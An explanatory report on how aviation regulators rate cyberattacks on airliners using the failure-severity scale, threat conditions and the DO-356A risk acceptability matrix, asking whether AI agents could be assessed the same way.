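# Rating cyberattacks on the aircraft failure-severity scale, and whether AI agents could be rated the same way

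## What is the aircraft severity scale, and why did attacks need a rule of their own?

The aircraft failure-severity scale grades what can go wrong on an aeroplane by how badly it would affect the aeroplane and the people in it. It has five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Before selling a new airliner, a manufacturer has to show its regulator that the more severe an outcome is on this scale, the rarer it will be. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe.

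Engineers built the scale to rate failures caused by broken parts and design mistakes. When airliners began to carry networks connected to the outside world, regulators also had to consider people who interfere with an aircraft's systems on purpose. Attacks are now rated in the same five classes. Under two linked standards, DO-326B/ED-202B and DO-356A/ED-203A (the first number in each pair is American, the second European), the class of a possible attack determines how much assurance a manufacturer must provide that its protections work.

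AI agents, systems that use an AI model to take actions through tools such as email, code or payments, pose a similar problem. An agent can do harm through its own error or because an outsider has planted instructions in something it reads, and its developer has to decide how strong the safeguards should be. Whether aviation's method could help depends on its details, starting with the severity scale.

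### The five classes

The rule behind the scale is paragraph 25.1309 in both the American and European airworthiness codes for large aeroplanes. It covers failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it that one or more failures cause or contribute to. For example, loss of cabin pressure is a failure condition, and a cracked valve is one of several failures that could cause it. Engineers grade each failure condition by its effect and assess its likelihood separately.

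The current American guidance on the paragraph is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that replaced a 1988 text. EASA's closely matching text is AMC 25.1309, where AMC stands for acceptable means of compliance. Each describes one way to satisfy the rule, but neither is binding, and an applicant may propose another.

The table gives the classes in outline, with the frequency each one allows and the development assurance level (DAL) it calls for.

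| Severity class | Effect on aircraft, crew and occupants | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Nothing that bears on safety; the aircraft can do all it could before, and the crew has no extra work | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work, well within the crew's abilities; perhaps some discomfort for passengers | May be "probable" (above 10⁻⁵) | D |
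| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work for the crew; passengers or cabin crew in distress, possibly injured | "Remote" (10⁻⁵ or less) | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; pilots so strained that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the pilots | "Extremely remote" (10⁻⁷ or less) | B |
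| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | "Extremely improbable" (10⁻⁹ or less) | A |

Whether a condition is major or hazardous depends largely on how it affects the pilots. They work much harder than usual in a major condition and may be unable to cope in a hazardous one. A condition in which nobody gets hurt can therefore still be hazardous if it removes most of the aircraft's safety margin.

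The definition of the top class has shifted over the years from what happens to the aeroplane to what happens to people. Lectromec's *Principles of EWIS System Safety*, a guide from a company that specialises in aircraft wiring, gives the older wording as a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and the newer one as multiple fatalities. People outside the aircraft are only a minor consideration. Under the FAA circular, applicants should consider, where relevant, the risk to ground crew working next to the aeroplane.

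### Severity sets the allowed rate

In the third column, the permitted probability falls as the severity rises. From "remote" upwards, each class is a hundred times stricter than the one before it. Lectromec puts "probable" above one in 100,000 per hour and "remote" between that and one in ten million. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, describes EASA's ceiling for the top class, one in a billion per flight hour, as an approximate value for "extremely improbable". "Extremely remote" covers the range between "remote" and "extremely improbable".

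The one-in-a-billion limit comes from dividing up an overall safety target. As the International Federation of Airworthiness reconstructs the reasoning, the target was less than one accident in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a typical large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, an equal share for each is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The hundred is a round assumption, and an aircraft with three hundred such conditions, all at their limit, would have three times the target accident rate. The limit has nevertheless lasted, and the Federation notes that EASA plans to apply it to electric air taxis when they carry passengers over congested areas.

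No test programme could observe such a rate, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aeroplane. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of components, which they can measure. In an invented example, a function survives as long as one of two computers works, and each computer fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is a tenth of the catastrophic limit.

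Probability calculations alone are not enough to certify an aircraft. Under the fail-safe principle that Sassofia summarises, a designer has to assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely its failure. The designer also cannot simply assume that the two computers in the example fail independently. The FAA circular has a section on common causes, which are single events that would disable both computers at once, such as the failure of a shared power supply or a fire in the bay that houses them.

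### Where a rate does not exist: development assurance

Even in ordinary safety work, some causes of failure have no failure rate. A mistake in a computer program does not change with age. The program does the wrong thing every time the triggering inputs arrive, and two computers running the same program will make the same mistake together. Nobody can assign a rate such as 10⁻⁵ per hour to a mistake they have not found.

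Aviation handles this with the levels in the last column of the table. Guidance from SAE, an engineering standards body, assigns each function or item a DAL from E up to A, according to the severity class of the failure condition it could contribute to. The level determines how completely the developer must write down the requirements, how far to test against them, and how often someone other than the author must check the work. A function whose error could bring down the aircraft starts at DAL A, while one whose error could only inconvenience the crew starts at D. If several independent parts would all have to go wrong to cause the failure, the guidance lets the developer lower the level for some of them.

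The DAL rests on the judgement that more careful work leaves fewer errors, and that the most care should go where an error would do the most harm. It does not estimate how many errors remain. Under 25.1309, severity therefore determines both the maximum probability allowed for random failures and how rigorous the work against errors must be. Only the first use needs a rate, and that difference becomes important when the cause is an attacker.

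### Why attacks do not fit the probability rule

A valve cracks at a rate that depends on metal, pressure and hours in service, and future valves of the same design will crack at roughly the same rate. Whether somebody attacks a particular airliner depends on who wants to, what they know and whether they expect to succeed, all of which can change in a day when someone publishes a flaw.

The record of past attacks is no substitute. According to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronics that control and monitor an aircraft. Statisticians can calculate an upper bound on a rate from a record with no events, but only by assuming that the future will resemble the past, and attackers may change what they do. Counts for the whole aviation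 sector vary widely. Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* lists 290 incidents reported by the sector to the US cybersecurity agency in 2020, 562 in 2022, 151 in 2024 and 352 in 2025. Those figures include airports and airline offices, and they depend on how willing people are to report incidents as well as how often attacks occur.

Multiplying failure rates also goes wrong for attacks. In the invented example, two computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours give a combined figure of 10⁻¹⁰ only because their failures are independent. If both run the same software, one flaw may let an attacker into both, and an attacker who finds it will use it on both at once. Attackers look for the same common causes of failure that safety engineers try to find and remove.

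Still, the lack of a rate for attacks doesn't fully explain why they got their own rule, because regulators applying 25.1309 had already dealt with causes that nobody could assign a probability, such as design errors. The FAA also exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirement, because evacuations can come about in too many ways to determine the probability, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Lightning and strong radio fields have their own rules, 25.1316 and 25.1317, in addition to 25.1309. Regulators could have dealt with attacks either within 25.1309 or in a separate rule.

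### Why the regulators chose a separate rule

In December 2014 the FAA's standing committee of industry advisers agreed to recommend whether electronic attacks on aircraft needed new rules, and a notice in the Federal Register (2015) invited experts to join the work. Aircraft and avionics makers, operators, standards bodies and regulators, including EASA, took part. The group delivered 30 recommendations in August 2016.

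The working group conceded that 25.1309 could have covered attacks. Its main objection was that the paragraph leaves out "intentional failure" and would have to be amended. Some of the other reasons were institutional. An amendment would take a very long time because so many parties with different views had a stake in 25.1309. Adding terrorism and other illicit acts to a paragraph about failures would also set an awkward precedent for the next security concern. Members disagreed strongly over a compromise that would have treated attacks, like lightning, as a particular risk within system safety. The group recommended a separate paragraph, but noted that applicants could still treat security much like a specific risk. It also let each manufacturer run its security assessment within its safety process or parallel to it.

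The FAA later gave a more categorical reason. In the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the proposal for a new rule, it found its existing regulations "inadequate and inappropriate" for the vulnerabilities that come with greater interconnection, and it named 25.1309 among them. (The list also contains 25.1319, the very paragraph that the same notice proposes to create, which looks like a drafting slip.)

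The FAA calls the existing paragraph inadequate for airliners, but it proposed no new rule for small aeroplanes and helicopters because it considers the existing paragraphs sufficient there. For helicopters, those are 27.1309 and 29.1309, the direct counterparts of the airliner paragraph. The agency adds that its advisers had mainly recommended policy, rather than regulation, for these aircraft. That is a generous reading, since Recommendation 10 of the working group asked for new regulations on helicopters, though only for hazardous and catastrophic effects. EASA did put security provisions into its codes for small aeroplanes and helicopters.

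The main argument for a separate rule is technically sound, because no one can give an attacker's choice a probability per flight hour. The other reasons are convenience, timing and scope. The technical argument rules out using the table's probability column for attacks, but the severity column still applies, because losing both engines is equally dangerous whether the cause is contaminated fuel or malicious code.

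### What counts as an attack

The new rule covers intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI), a term the American and European standards bodies had developed jointly. The FAA defines it as an event "with the potential to affect the aircraft due to human action", where the action results from unauthorized access to information or aircraft system interfaces, or from their unauthorized use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction. The definition includes malware and the effects of external systems, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming.

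The working group took the term apart word by word, and the results are less obvious than the words:

- *Intentional* refers to whoever started the chain. A mechanic who plugs an infected USB stick into an aircraft system has made an innocent mistake, yet the event is an IUEI, because the author of the malware meant harm.
- *Unauthorized* means that the system's design does not permit the activity.
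- *Electronic* here means digital. A digital attack that travels over an analogue connection counts, and an analogue attack on digital hardware does not. A hammer does not count either.

The attacker's location does not matter, and the target does not need a network connection, since a USB stick can deliver an attack. Trying to exploit a software flaw that a programmer introduced by accident is an IUEI, but the flaw itself is not.

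The rule is also limited to IUEI that could harm the aeroplane's safety. The working group gave the example of an onboard device that handles passengers' credit cards. Its security matters to the airline and the passengers, but it falls outside certification unless somebody could use it to reach systems that affect safety. An effect on the aircraft's safety caused by an IUEI is called a threat condition. It is the counterpart of the failure condition and is graded on the same five classes.

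### From special conditions to a general rule

The Boeing 787 was the first aircraft to raise the problem. The FAA had no rule on cyberattacks, so it used a special condition, which is a rule for one particular aircraft, engine or propeller design with an unusual feature that the general code doesn't adequately cover. The working group says the FAA first did this in 2005, for the 787, but the FAA dates the practice to 2009.

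Early conditions dealt with the danger of access from outside, through public networks such as the internet, and from within, for instance by a passenger who tries to reach flight systems through the entertainment screens. Over time the FAA's requirements became fairly stable. A manufacturer must isolate or protect the aircraft from unauthorized access, prevent malicious or inadvertent changes to the systems needed for safe operation, and establish procedures that keep the protections working in service.

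Each special condition had a companion document, called an issue paper, that set out what would satisfy the FAA. For some years, then, the working criteria for airliner security were in papers written for individual projects, which the public could not read because they contained the manufacturers' proprietary information. The working group counted more than 20 special conditions over about ten years, and the FAA counted 68 from 2013 to 2022. Even allowing for different ways of counting, special conditions had begun as exceptions and become routine.

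The text the working group recommended in 2016 has two sentences. The first requires that the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks, "considered separately and in relation to other systems", be protected from any IUEI that may harm safety, and that the applicant show this by identifying, assessing and mitigating the security risks "as necessary". The second requires instructions for keeping the protection effective once the aircraft is in service. The first sentence mentions other systems because an attack can start in a harmless place and spread.

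EASA acted before the FAA. It published a draft in February 2019 and adopted it on 1 July 2020 as paragraph 25.1319 of its code for large aeroplanes, using the recommended wording directly. The accompanying guidance on how to comply, AMC 20-42, appeared in EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020). Congress had told the FAA in an October 2018 law to consider revising its own code along the same lines, and the agency published its proposed 25.1319 on 21 August 2024. Nine days later it signed the new circular on 25.1309, which accompanied changes to that paragraph. The FAA was therefore revising the failure rule and drafting a separate attack rule in the same month.

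The FAA expected to apply the same substantive requirements under the rule, by the same methods as before, and it described the effect on manufacturers as not significant. It estimated that it would save about $92,000 a year by no longer having to write special conditions. It had no estimate of manufacturers' savings and asked them to supply one. Manufacturers stand to gain more than the FAA, because they would face one set of requirements in the US and Europe.

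The American rule was still a proposal in mid-2026. On 1 June, Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows US security regulation, reported another set of cybersecurity special conditions and noted that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. It also called the new conditions less extensive than the 2024 proposal, which seems slightly at odds with the FAA's statement that the proposal codifies existing practice. In July the GAO still referred to the FAA's "current and proposed" certification process, which it found aligned with all the key practices it had identified for reducing cybersecurity risks to avionics.

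The recommended text does not mention any of the five severity classes. The law requires mitigation "as necessary" without specifying how much is necessary. The scale appears in the guidance instead. The FAA says it would expect applicants to assess how severe the effect of each threat condition would be, in line with the methods already used for special conditions. EASA tells applicants to weigh the severity of the consequences against the difficulty of the attack, using the classes from the 1309 paragraphs. Even within EASA's guidance, the class alone does not determine whether a threat condition is acceptable. EASA says that one with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat, but acceptable on a large helicopter.

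### Which document does what

The details are in three pairs of standards, each with a DO document from RTCA, an American standards body, and an ED document from EUROCAE, its European counterpart. EASA recognises the two documents in each pair as equivalent.

DO-326/ED-202 describes the security activities an applicant carries out during development and certification, and the data and evidence each activity has to produce. DO-356/ED-203 supplies the methods for these activities, including how to derive a security assurance level (SAL) from the severity of a threat condition and the difficulty of the attack. The SAL is a grade from 0 to 3 for the confidence required in a protection. DO-355/ED-204 covers the aircraft after delivery, when operators and maintenance staff have to keep the protections working.

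In 2014 RTCA published the first versions of DO-355 and DO-356, along with DO-326A, a revision of its process document. Of the three, only DO-356, the methods document, was unsettled. In 2016 the working group asked for harmonised American and European material, particularly on which risks are acceptable and how much assurance a protection needs, the two steps that use severity. The revised methods document, DO-356A/ED-203A, followed in June 2018.

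In AMC 20-42, EASA accepts ED-202A, ED-203A and ED-204 as a way to comply with its rule. As with the guidance on 25.1309, a manufacturer may use another method if EASA agrees. The FAA also accepts the standards as a means of compliance, and its draft circular refers applicants to the guidance they had already been using for special conditions.

EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), or ED-202B, replaced ED-202A in October 2024. According to EUROCAE, the main changes are better discussions of the security process and of how to analyse the impact of a later change to the aircraft, and a new questionnaire for that analysis. None of the listed changes concerns how attacks are graded. AMC 20-42 as issued in 2020 names ED-202A, so a manufacturer that relies on that text but prefers to use ED-202B is formally proposing an alternative.

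The methods document is still the 2018 edition. In July 2026 EUROCAE published ER-042, *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards*, which answers questions from industry about applying ED-202B and ED-203A to real aircraft programmes. Many of these questions had already gone to certification authorities or to experts responsible for interpreting the standard. Each answer is at most two pages long, and longer discussion papers cover the sections of ED-203A that need more explanation. EUROCAE states that the responses do not affect compliance, so a manufacturer can use ER-042 to learn how the committee understands its own text but not to settle a dispute with a regulator.

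## How does an attack get its severity class?

An attack's severity class depends on what it could do to the aeroplane and the people in it. *Incorporating DO-326A security airworthiness into software-development life cycle* (Camacho, 2022) describes the process in seven steps. The manufacturer agrees a plan with the regulator, fixes the scope, assesses the risk, decides whether that risk is acceptable, builds protections, measures how well they work and summarises the evidence. Engineers assign the class during the risk assessment, before they decide on protections, and attacks outside the scope don't get one.

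Suppose an airliner has a wireless unit with two jobs. On the ground, it receives new navigation databases from the airline and passes them to the two navigation computers. These databases hold the positions and heights that the computers follow when the aeroplane approaches an airport. In flight, the unit sends the aeroplane's position to the pilots' tablets.

### Fixing the scope

The scope consists of the assets, the interfaces through which someone could reach them, and the boundaries where trust changes. Assets include an attacker's final targets and anything that could serve as a stepping stone to them. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (F3532, 2023), written for small aeroplanes, includes functions, equipment, data and interfaces as assets. In the example, the assets are the wireless unit, the navigation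 computers and the database.

Engineers then map how data crosses the security perimeter, the boundary between the aircraft's systems and everything outside. They record the physical route, such as Wi-Fi or a cable, and the logical route, which shows which programs exchange data and what they send. Under F3532, if all information flows outwards, a short statement saying so in the certification plan is enough, and no further security work is needed. The position data sent to the tablets would qualify if the tablets could send nothing back, but the incoming databases would not.

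The boundaries depend on assumptions about whom and what to trust. The working group that advised the FAA in 2016 gave one manufacturer's assumptions as an example of a method that several regulators had accepted. The manufacturer trusted the flight deck, the cargo compartment and the landing gear area, but not the cabin or its lavatories. It trusted airlines, airports, suppliers and repair shops, but not passengers. It also trusted GPS and the radio beams that guide landings, but not data arriving over an internet-type connection.

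Once an analyst labels a source trustworthy, the method doesn't require them to consider threats from it. The analysis of the wireless unit would still cover a tampered database, even though the airline is trusted, because the database arrives over Wi-Fi. The original DO-356 offered a graded alternative, in which people who handle assets with potentially catastrophic effects must meet the highest level of trust.

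The working group wanted applicants to submit these assumptions to the regulator for agreement. It also warned that a company that later modifies an aircraft could wrongly exclude threats that the original manufacturer had considered relevant.

The assumptions behind a rating can determine whether an attack gets a severity class at all, as with GPS. The working group's definition of an IUEI covers imitation of a genuine system, which would include a false GPS signal. ASTM F3532 nevertheless excludes satellite navigation, ground-based navigation aids and aircraft position broadcasts, on the grounds that other rules cover those services. In 2024 the FAA listed digital data from GPS among the possible sources of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. A false GPS position and a tampered database could both cause an aeroplane to fly into a hill, but F3532 would assign a severity class only to the database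 tampering.

The description of the system can also be wrong. Alex Lomas, who tests avionics for the security company Pen Test Partners, writes in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a* (2025) that testers begin by checking whether a device contains more subsystems than its designers listed, or whether someone left a debugging port open. Lomas treats this as part of the later assurance work. If testers find an undocumented port at that stage, they might have to revisit the scope, because the port may open a route to an effect that nobody has rated.

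### From failure conditions to threat conditions

The security team can base an attack's severity on the functional hazard assessment, which engineers write as part of ordinary safety work. It lists what the aircraft's systems are supposed to do, how each function could fail and how severe the result would be. For each failure condition, the security team checks whether somebody could cause it through one of the interfaces in the scope. If so, it becomes a candidate threat condition, and the safety team's rating is the natural starting point. F3532 tells applicants to work this way, by relating the effect of each affected function to the severity in the safety documents.

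This reuse is reasonable because severity does not depend on the cause. *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a December 2024 report by contractors for EASA, states that a threat or hazard that materialises appears as a failure condition "distinguishable only by its intentional or unintentional origin".

The list is only a starting point because it was written with faults in mind. A random fault in the database would probably scramble some numbers, and the navigation computer would reject the file because its checksum, a number calculated from the contents, would no longer match. An attacker can change the heights and recalculate the checksum so that the file looks intact. A digital signature, which needs a secret key, would be much harder to forge. An attacker can also choose plausible values and alter the data for only one airport, so that routine use reveals nothing.

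The working group's examples of attacks include several other effects that faults rarely produce. Malware can wait for a particular event before it acts. An attacker can flood a data bus, the shared line over which components communicate, until legitimate messages no longer get through. An attacker may also use a function as designed, but at a dangerous moment. So the working group wanted even the first, brief security assessment to consider whether an attack would change a system's hazard classification.

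Once engineers have a complete list of threat conditions, they rate each one by its effect, using the same five classes. F3532 then requires at least one threat scenario for each condition, naming the attack's source, its route and any protections along the way. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) puts attack paths before safety consequences. Either order can work, because the severity class does not depend on the attack path. A false approach path is equally severe whether an attacker needs a year or an afternoon to plant it. Engineers rate the difficulty of the attack separately, then combine that rating with severity.

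### Why false data can be worse than no data

ASTM's definition of failure includes both a function stopping and a function doing the wrong thing. These failures can be rated two severity classes apart, as with the navigation database.

Suppose the airliner is approaching an airport among hills, at night and in cloud. If an attacker has deleted the database, the navigation computers report that they have no path to follow. The pilots stop the approach, climb, and either use ground radio aids or fly to another airport. Their workload rises sharply and their safety margin shrinks, but they know what has happened and can still cope. An engineer would probably rate this as major.

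If the attacker has instead lowered the stored heights by 300 metres, the screens show a normal approach while the autopilot flies the aeroplane down towards a hillside. The pilots have other instruments, but little reason to doubt the ones in front of them. The natural rating is catastrophic. An applicant might argue for hazardous if a terrain warning would reliably sound in time for the pilots to climb away, but would have to show that the same attacker could not also interfere with the warning.

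Losing a system can also be more severe than having it give wrong information. On an aircraft that pilots control only through computers, losing all of those computers would be catastrophic, while a slightly wrong cabin temperature reading would not matter much. Severity depends on whether the crew would notice the problem and whether they would have another way to do the job. Crews often notice a loss more easily than wrong information because a blank screen is obvious.

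False data can be dangerous even if it never reaches the cockpit. The FAA notes that attacks on engine and propeller systems could corrupt the data maintenance staff use to monitor engine health, as well as the data on crew displays. A worn engine could then stay in service because its records look normal, and the attack might not affect a flight until weeks later.

Theft of information is harder to place on the scale. Security engineers usually protect the availability, integrity (correctness) and confidentiality of information. The first two correspond to loss and false data, but stealing a secret key breaches confidentiality and has no safety effect until someone uses the key. The theft therefore belongs in a threat scenario, as one step towards a failure condition that has its own severity class. F3532 defines availability and integrity but not confidentiality.

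### Why redundancy protects less against an attacker

Duplicate computers meet the probability limits only if their failures are independent. In the example, random faults would rarely affect both navigation computers in the same hour. If they did, the computers would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs would probably reveal the problem.

Both computers load the same database, though. If an attacker alters it before it reaches the aeroplane, both will calculate the same wrong path and the comparison will show no difference.

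The aviation industry has procedures to keep accidental errors out of navigation databases, but an attacker is deliberately trying to get an error past them.

In a safety assessment, engineers can accept the risk that both computers will go wrong together if random faults are unlikely enough to cause it. They can't accept the risk on those grounds in a security assessment, so they have to rate "both computers show the same false path" as a threat condition. They also have to rate combinations across different functions, such as a false approach path together with a silent terrain warning. Engineers may never have analysed that combination for safety, because two unrelated faults would almost never coincide in the few minutes when it mattered, but an attacker who can reach both systems can cause both at once.

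Engineers cannot rate every combination of functions, because an aircraft with 100 functions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. They can instead look for what the functions share, such as software, a network or a way of loading data, and rate together those that an attacker could reach by the same route. The result then depends on a good map of the system, which is another reason the scope matters.

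Redundancy still helps if the attacker would have to defeat each part separately. In an example about false GPS signals, the working group accepted that an applicant could claim a lower likelihood of successful deception if the aircraft compares GPS with other navigation systems, since that comparison is part of the certified design. It also wanted the applicant to consider how well the comparison performs. It did not accept a lower likelihood on the grounds that passengers have never brought a GPS transmitter on board, unless somebody monitors for such devices. A comparison that works can also change the effect, because the crew then knows that the position is unreliable, and losing that function may be less severe than trusting a false position.

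### How harmless systems become a route to dangerous ones

If the wireless unit failed completely, the pilots' tablets would stop showing the aeroplane's position and the airline would have to load databases by cable. This failure would be minor at most on the functional hazard assessment. But the unit can write to the navigation computers, and a tampered database that passes through it could have catastrophic effects. If engineers rated the unit only by its own failure, they would miss the most serious threat condition that involves it.

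The working group's members did not fully agree on whether to protect systems with no safety effect or only a minor one. Some considered it an unnecessary expense. Members generally agreed that such systems do not need protection for their own sake, but that engineers have to check what those systems connect to. The first check can be brief. It covers where the system sits in the aircraft's networks, what it connects to inside and outside the aircraft, which way data flows, and whether any connection is active during maintenance. Connections used only on the ground still count because much of an aircraft's software is replaced during maintenance.

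The working group drew practical rules from these answers. A system rated minor or lower needs no protection if it has no internal connection to a system rated major or higher, even if it connects to the outside world. It also needs none if it can only read from other systems and something resistant to attack, such as the hardware, enforces that limit. If it can write to a system rated major or higher, even through several other systems of any class, the more critical system needs protection.

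These rules focus protection on the important systems. For example, a manufacturer could have the navigation computers verify the origin of each database, and would not necessarily have to harden every device that might pass one along. The working group allowed protection by procedure as well as by design.

Equipment added after delivery is harder to assess. A company that installs it under a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, may not have the original manufacturer's data. The company can avoid much of the analysis by showing that the new system is isolated from the aircraft's systems or can only receive data from them. If the new system can send data to them, the company needs the manufacturer's help or has to do its own security risk assessment. The working group acknowledged this difficulty but did not relieve such companies of the burden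 of proof.

In February 2026 the FAA also adopted a directive requiring locks on network interfaces in certain Bombardier aeroplanes already in service, to prevent unauthorized access. According to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), Transport Canada had issued its own directive a year earlier to correct an unsafe condition. "Unsafe condition" is a legal threshold for action on aircraft in service, not one of the five severity classes, but the directives show that an exposed connection can be enough to require a change.

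### Where the obligation to act begins

For airliners, security standards generally have to cover only systems rated major or above. Lomas reports that ED-203A uses this threshold, but that lower-rated systems may still merit evaluation. The working group had reached much the same position in 2016, before the current edition of ED-203A. The threshold in F3532 is one class higher, at hazardous.

| Class of the threat condition | Airliners, as Lomas and the working group describe the practice | Small aeroplanes under ASTM F3532 |
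|---|---|---|
| No safety effect or minor | Brief check of connections; no protection unless the system offers a route to something rated major or higher | Record the assessment and stop |
| Major | Full security assessment, and protection according to its result | Record the assessment and stop |
| Hazardous or catastrophic | Full security assessment, and protection according to its result | Full security assessment, with protections where the risk is unacceptable |

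F3532 was written for normal category aeroplanes, which have at most 19 passenger seats. Every applicant whose aeroplane receives data from outside completes a preliminary assessment that records the data flows and the resulting threat conditions. If no threat condition is worse than major, the applicant can stop there, as long as the assumptions in the assessment still hold as the design develops. A new incoming data link would require another look at the assessment. ASTM also includes threat conditions that start somewhere harmless but spread through connected systems and end in a hazardous or catastrophic failure, so these require the full process too.

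The working group's general reasons for treating aircraft types differently were that their exposure differs, an accident to a larger aircraft harms more people, and airliners may be more attractive targets. These are reasonable grounds for spending less effort on small aircraft. But a major condition is no less severe for the people on board, and the higher threshold lets manufacturers using F3532 accept some risks that an airliner manufacturer would have to examine further. EASA's guidance allows a similar difference between large aeroplanes and large helicopters.

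The work required for a major threat condition also depends on which standard the applicant chooses. According to AIA, the American aerospace trade association, makers of small aeroplanes and helicopters may use either the RTCA standards or ASTM's. For similar aircraft with the same major threat condition, a company using the RTCA standards would assess how difficult the attack is and whether the protections are adequate, while one using ASTM's F3532 could record the condition and stop there. Under F3532, a "moderate" level of protection is adequate against a major threat condition, so a company that chooses to go further has a target.

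The rules for airliners contain neither threshold. They cover any IUEI that may harm safety, including those with minor effects. But they require mitigation only "as necessary", so an applicant can identify a minor threat condition, explain why it needs no protection and add none.

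## How are severity and attack difficulty combined into an assurance level?

Engineers compare the calculated probability of a failure condition with the limit for its severity class. A threat condition has no such probability, so the manufacturer estimates how hard the attack would be, converts the estimate into a level of threat, and looks up whether that level is acceptable for the class. If it isn't, the manufacturer has to add protections, which the standards call security measures. The severity class also affects how much assurance each measure needs.

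The method comes from EUROCAE's ED-203A, *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018). The standard isn't free, but a security tester has described its scoring factors, a software company has reproduced its table of acceptable risks, and a German researcher has summarised its rule for assurance levels. None of the three gives the number of points for each answer.

### Scoring the attack

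Lomas, the avionics tester, lists three factors in attack difficulty. Preparation means are what the attacker needs beforehand, from public information to insider knowledge. The window of opportunity is when the attack can work, from any time to specific flight modes only. Execution means are the skill needed during the attack, from layperson to expert, and the equipment, from standard to purpose-built. The harder these factors make the attack, the higher the protection score, which runs from 0 (none) to 30 (very high).

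The assessor scores each route an attacker could take rather than the whole system. Lomas notes that the assessor has to calculate every possible pivot, or step from one compromised component to the next. Because attackers can choose their route, a hard route offers little protection if an easier one leads to the same place.

Raters can easily give too many points for a narrow window of opportunity. At a meeting of the American and European committees drafting ED-203A, a Honeywell engineer presented a way to rate likelihood and said that a narrow window reduces exposure only to the extent that the attacker can't choose the moment (RTCA, 2017). If a data port is live for ten minutes at each airport stop, a random fault would rarely fall within those ten minutes, but an attacker who knows the routine can wait for them.

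The level of threat falls as the protection score rises. A score near 0 means a very high level of threat, and a score near 30 means an extremely low one, because the attack is very hard. The levels in between are high, moderate and low. The cutoff scores between levels and the points for each factor are still unconfirmed.

Ministero della Difesa's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), an Italian directive for military aircraft, rates attacks another way, by grading the attacker and the aircraft separately. An analyst gives points for the attacker's attributes, such as experience, equipment and knowledge of the system, divides each score by its maximum and adds up the results. The analyst does the same for the aircraft's exposure, using attributes such as its architecture and known vulnerabilities. A five-by-five table then converts the two grades into a likelihood, from unlikely to frequent.

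The Italian method treats the attacker's capability as stable, so a manufacturer lowers the likelihood mainly by reducing exposure. But against an attacker of very high capability, even very low exposure gives the second-highest likelihood in the table. Lomas's factors describe what the attack requires, so the assessor does not have to estimate who might attempt it. A measure that makes the attack require rarer skills also improves the score directly.

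### The risk acceptability matrix

Wind River, which sells operating systems for avionics, reproduces the matrix from DO-356A in a white paper. The columns are the severity of the threat condition and the rows are the level of threat. Each cell is marked "yes" if the risk is acceptable and "no" if it is not.

| Level of threat | No safety effect | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
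| Very high | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| High | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extremely low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the 25 combinations of severity and level of threat are unacceptable. A threat condition with a minor effect or none is acceptable however easy the attack is. The level of threat can be at most moderate for a major effect, low for a hazardous effect, and extremely low for a catastrophic effect.

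The limit gets stricter with each severity class from major upwards, as it does under the probability rule, but the matrix does not put numbers on the gaps between threat levels.

The "very high" and "high" rows are identical, so an assessor does not need to choose between them. The boundary between high and moderate matters only for major threat conditions, the one between moderate and low only for hazardous ones, and the one between low and extremely low only for catastrophic ones. For each threat condition, an assessor can therefore focus on whether the attack is hard enough to fall on the acceptable side of the boundary for its class.

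Even a catastrophic threat condition is acceptable if the level of threat is extremely low. A manufacturer does not have to show that such an attack is impossible, just as 25.1309 does not require a catastrophic failure to be impossible.

If a threat condition falls in an unacceptable cell, EASA tells the applicant to analyse and implement further protection, evaluate how effective it is, and repeat the comparison until all remaining risks are acceptable. Most protections move the threat condition down the matrix by making the attack harder. A digital signature makes it harder to load a false database but doesn't make the false database less dangerous. Similarly, the Italian directive's model keeps severity fixed while protective measures reduce the likelihood.

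A design change can also lower a threat condition's severity class if it gives the crew another way to cope, but the safety team has to agree to the new class. At the 2017 meeting, the committees expected the safety engineers to reassess any design that had security measures added. Security measures can cause failures too, for instance if a signature check wrongly rejects a genuine database.

### From severity class to SAL

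A protection score is valid only if the security measures work. If the code that checks digital signatures contains a mistake, for example, a measure that earned many points may not stop an attacker. Each measure therefore also needs a security assurance level (SAL).

According to Blecken, Hintze and God's *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*, the security risk analysis determines the SAL, which in turn determines how many of the standard's assurance objectives apply. In the definitions Wind River reproduces, SAL 3 is the strongest level, and all the objectives apply. SAL 2 is similar on the security-specific objectives but has much lighter requirements for how the measure is developed. SAL 1 is the minimum and is suitable for additional protection or hardening. SAL 0 means no protective effect.

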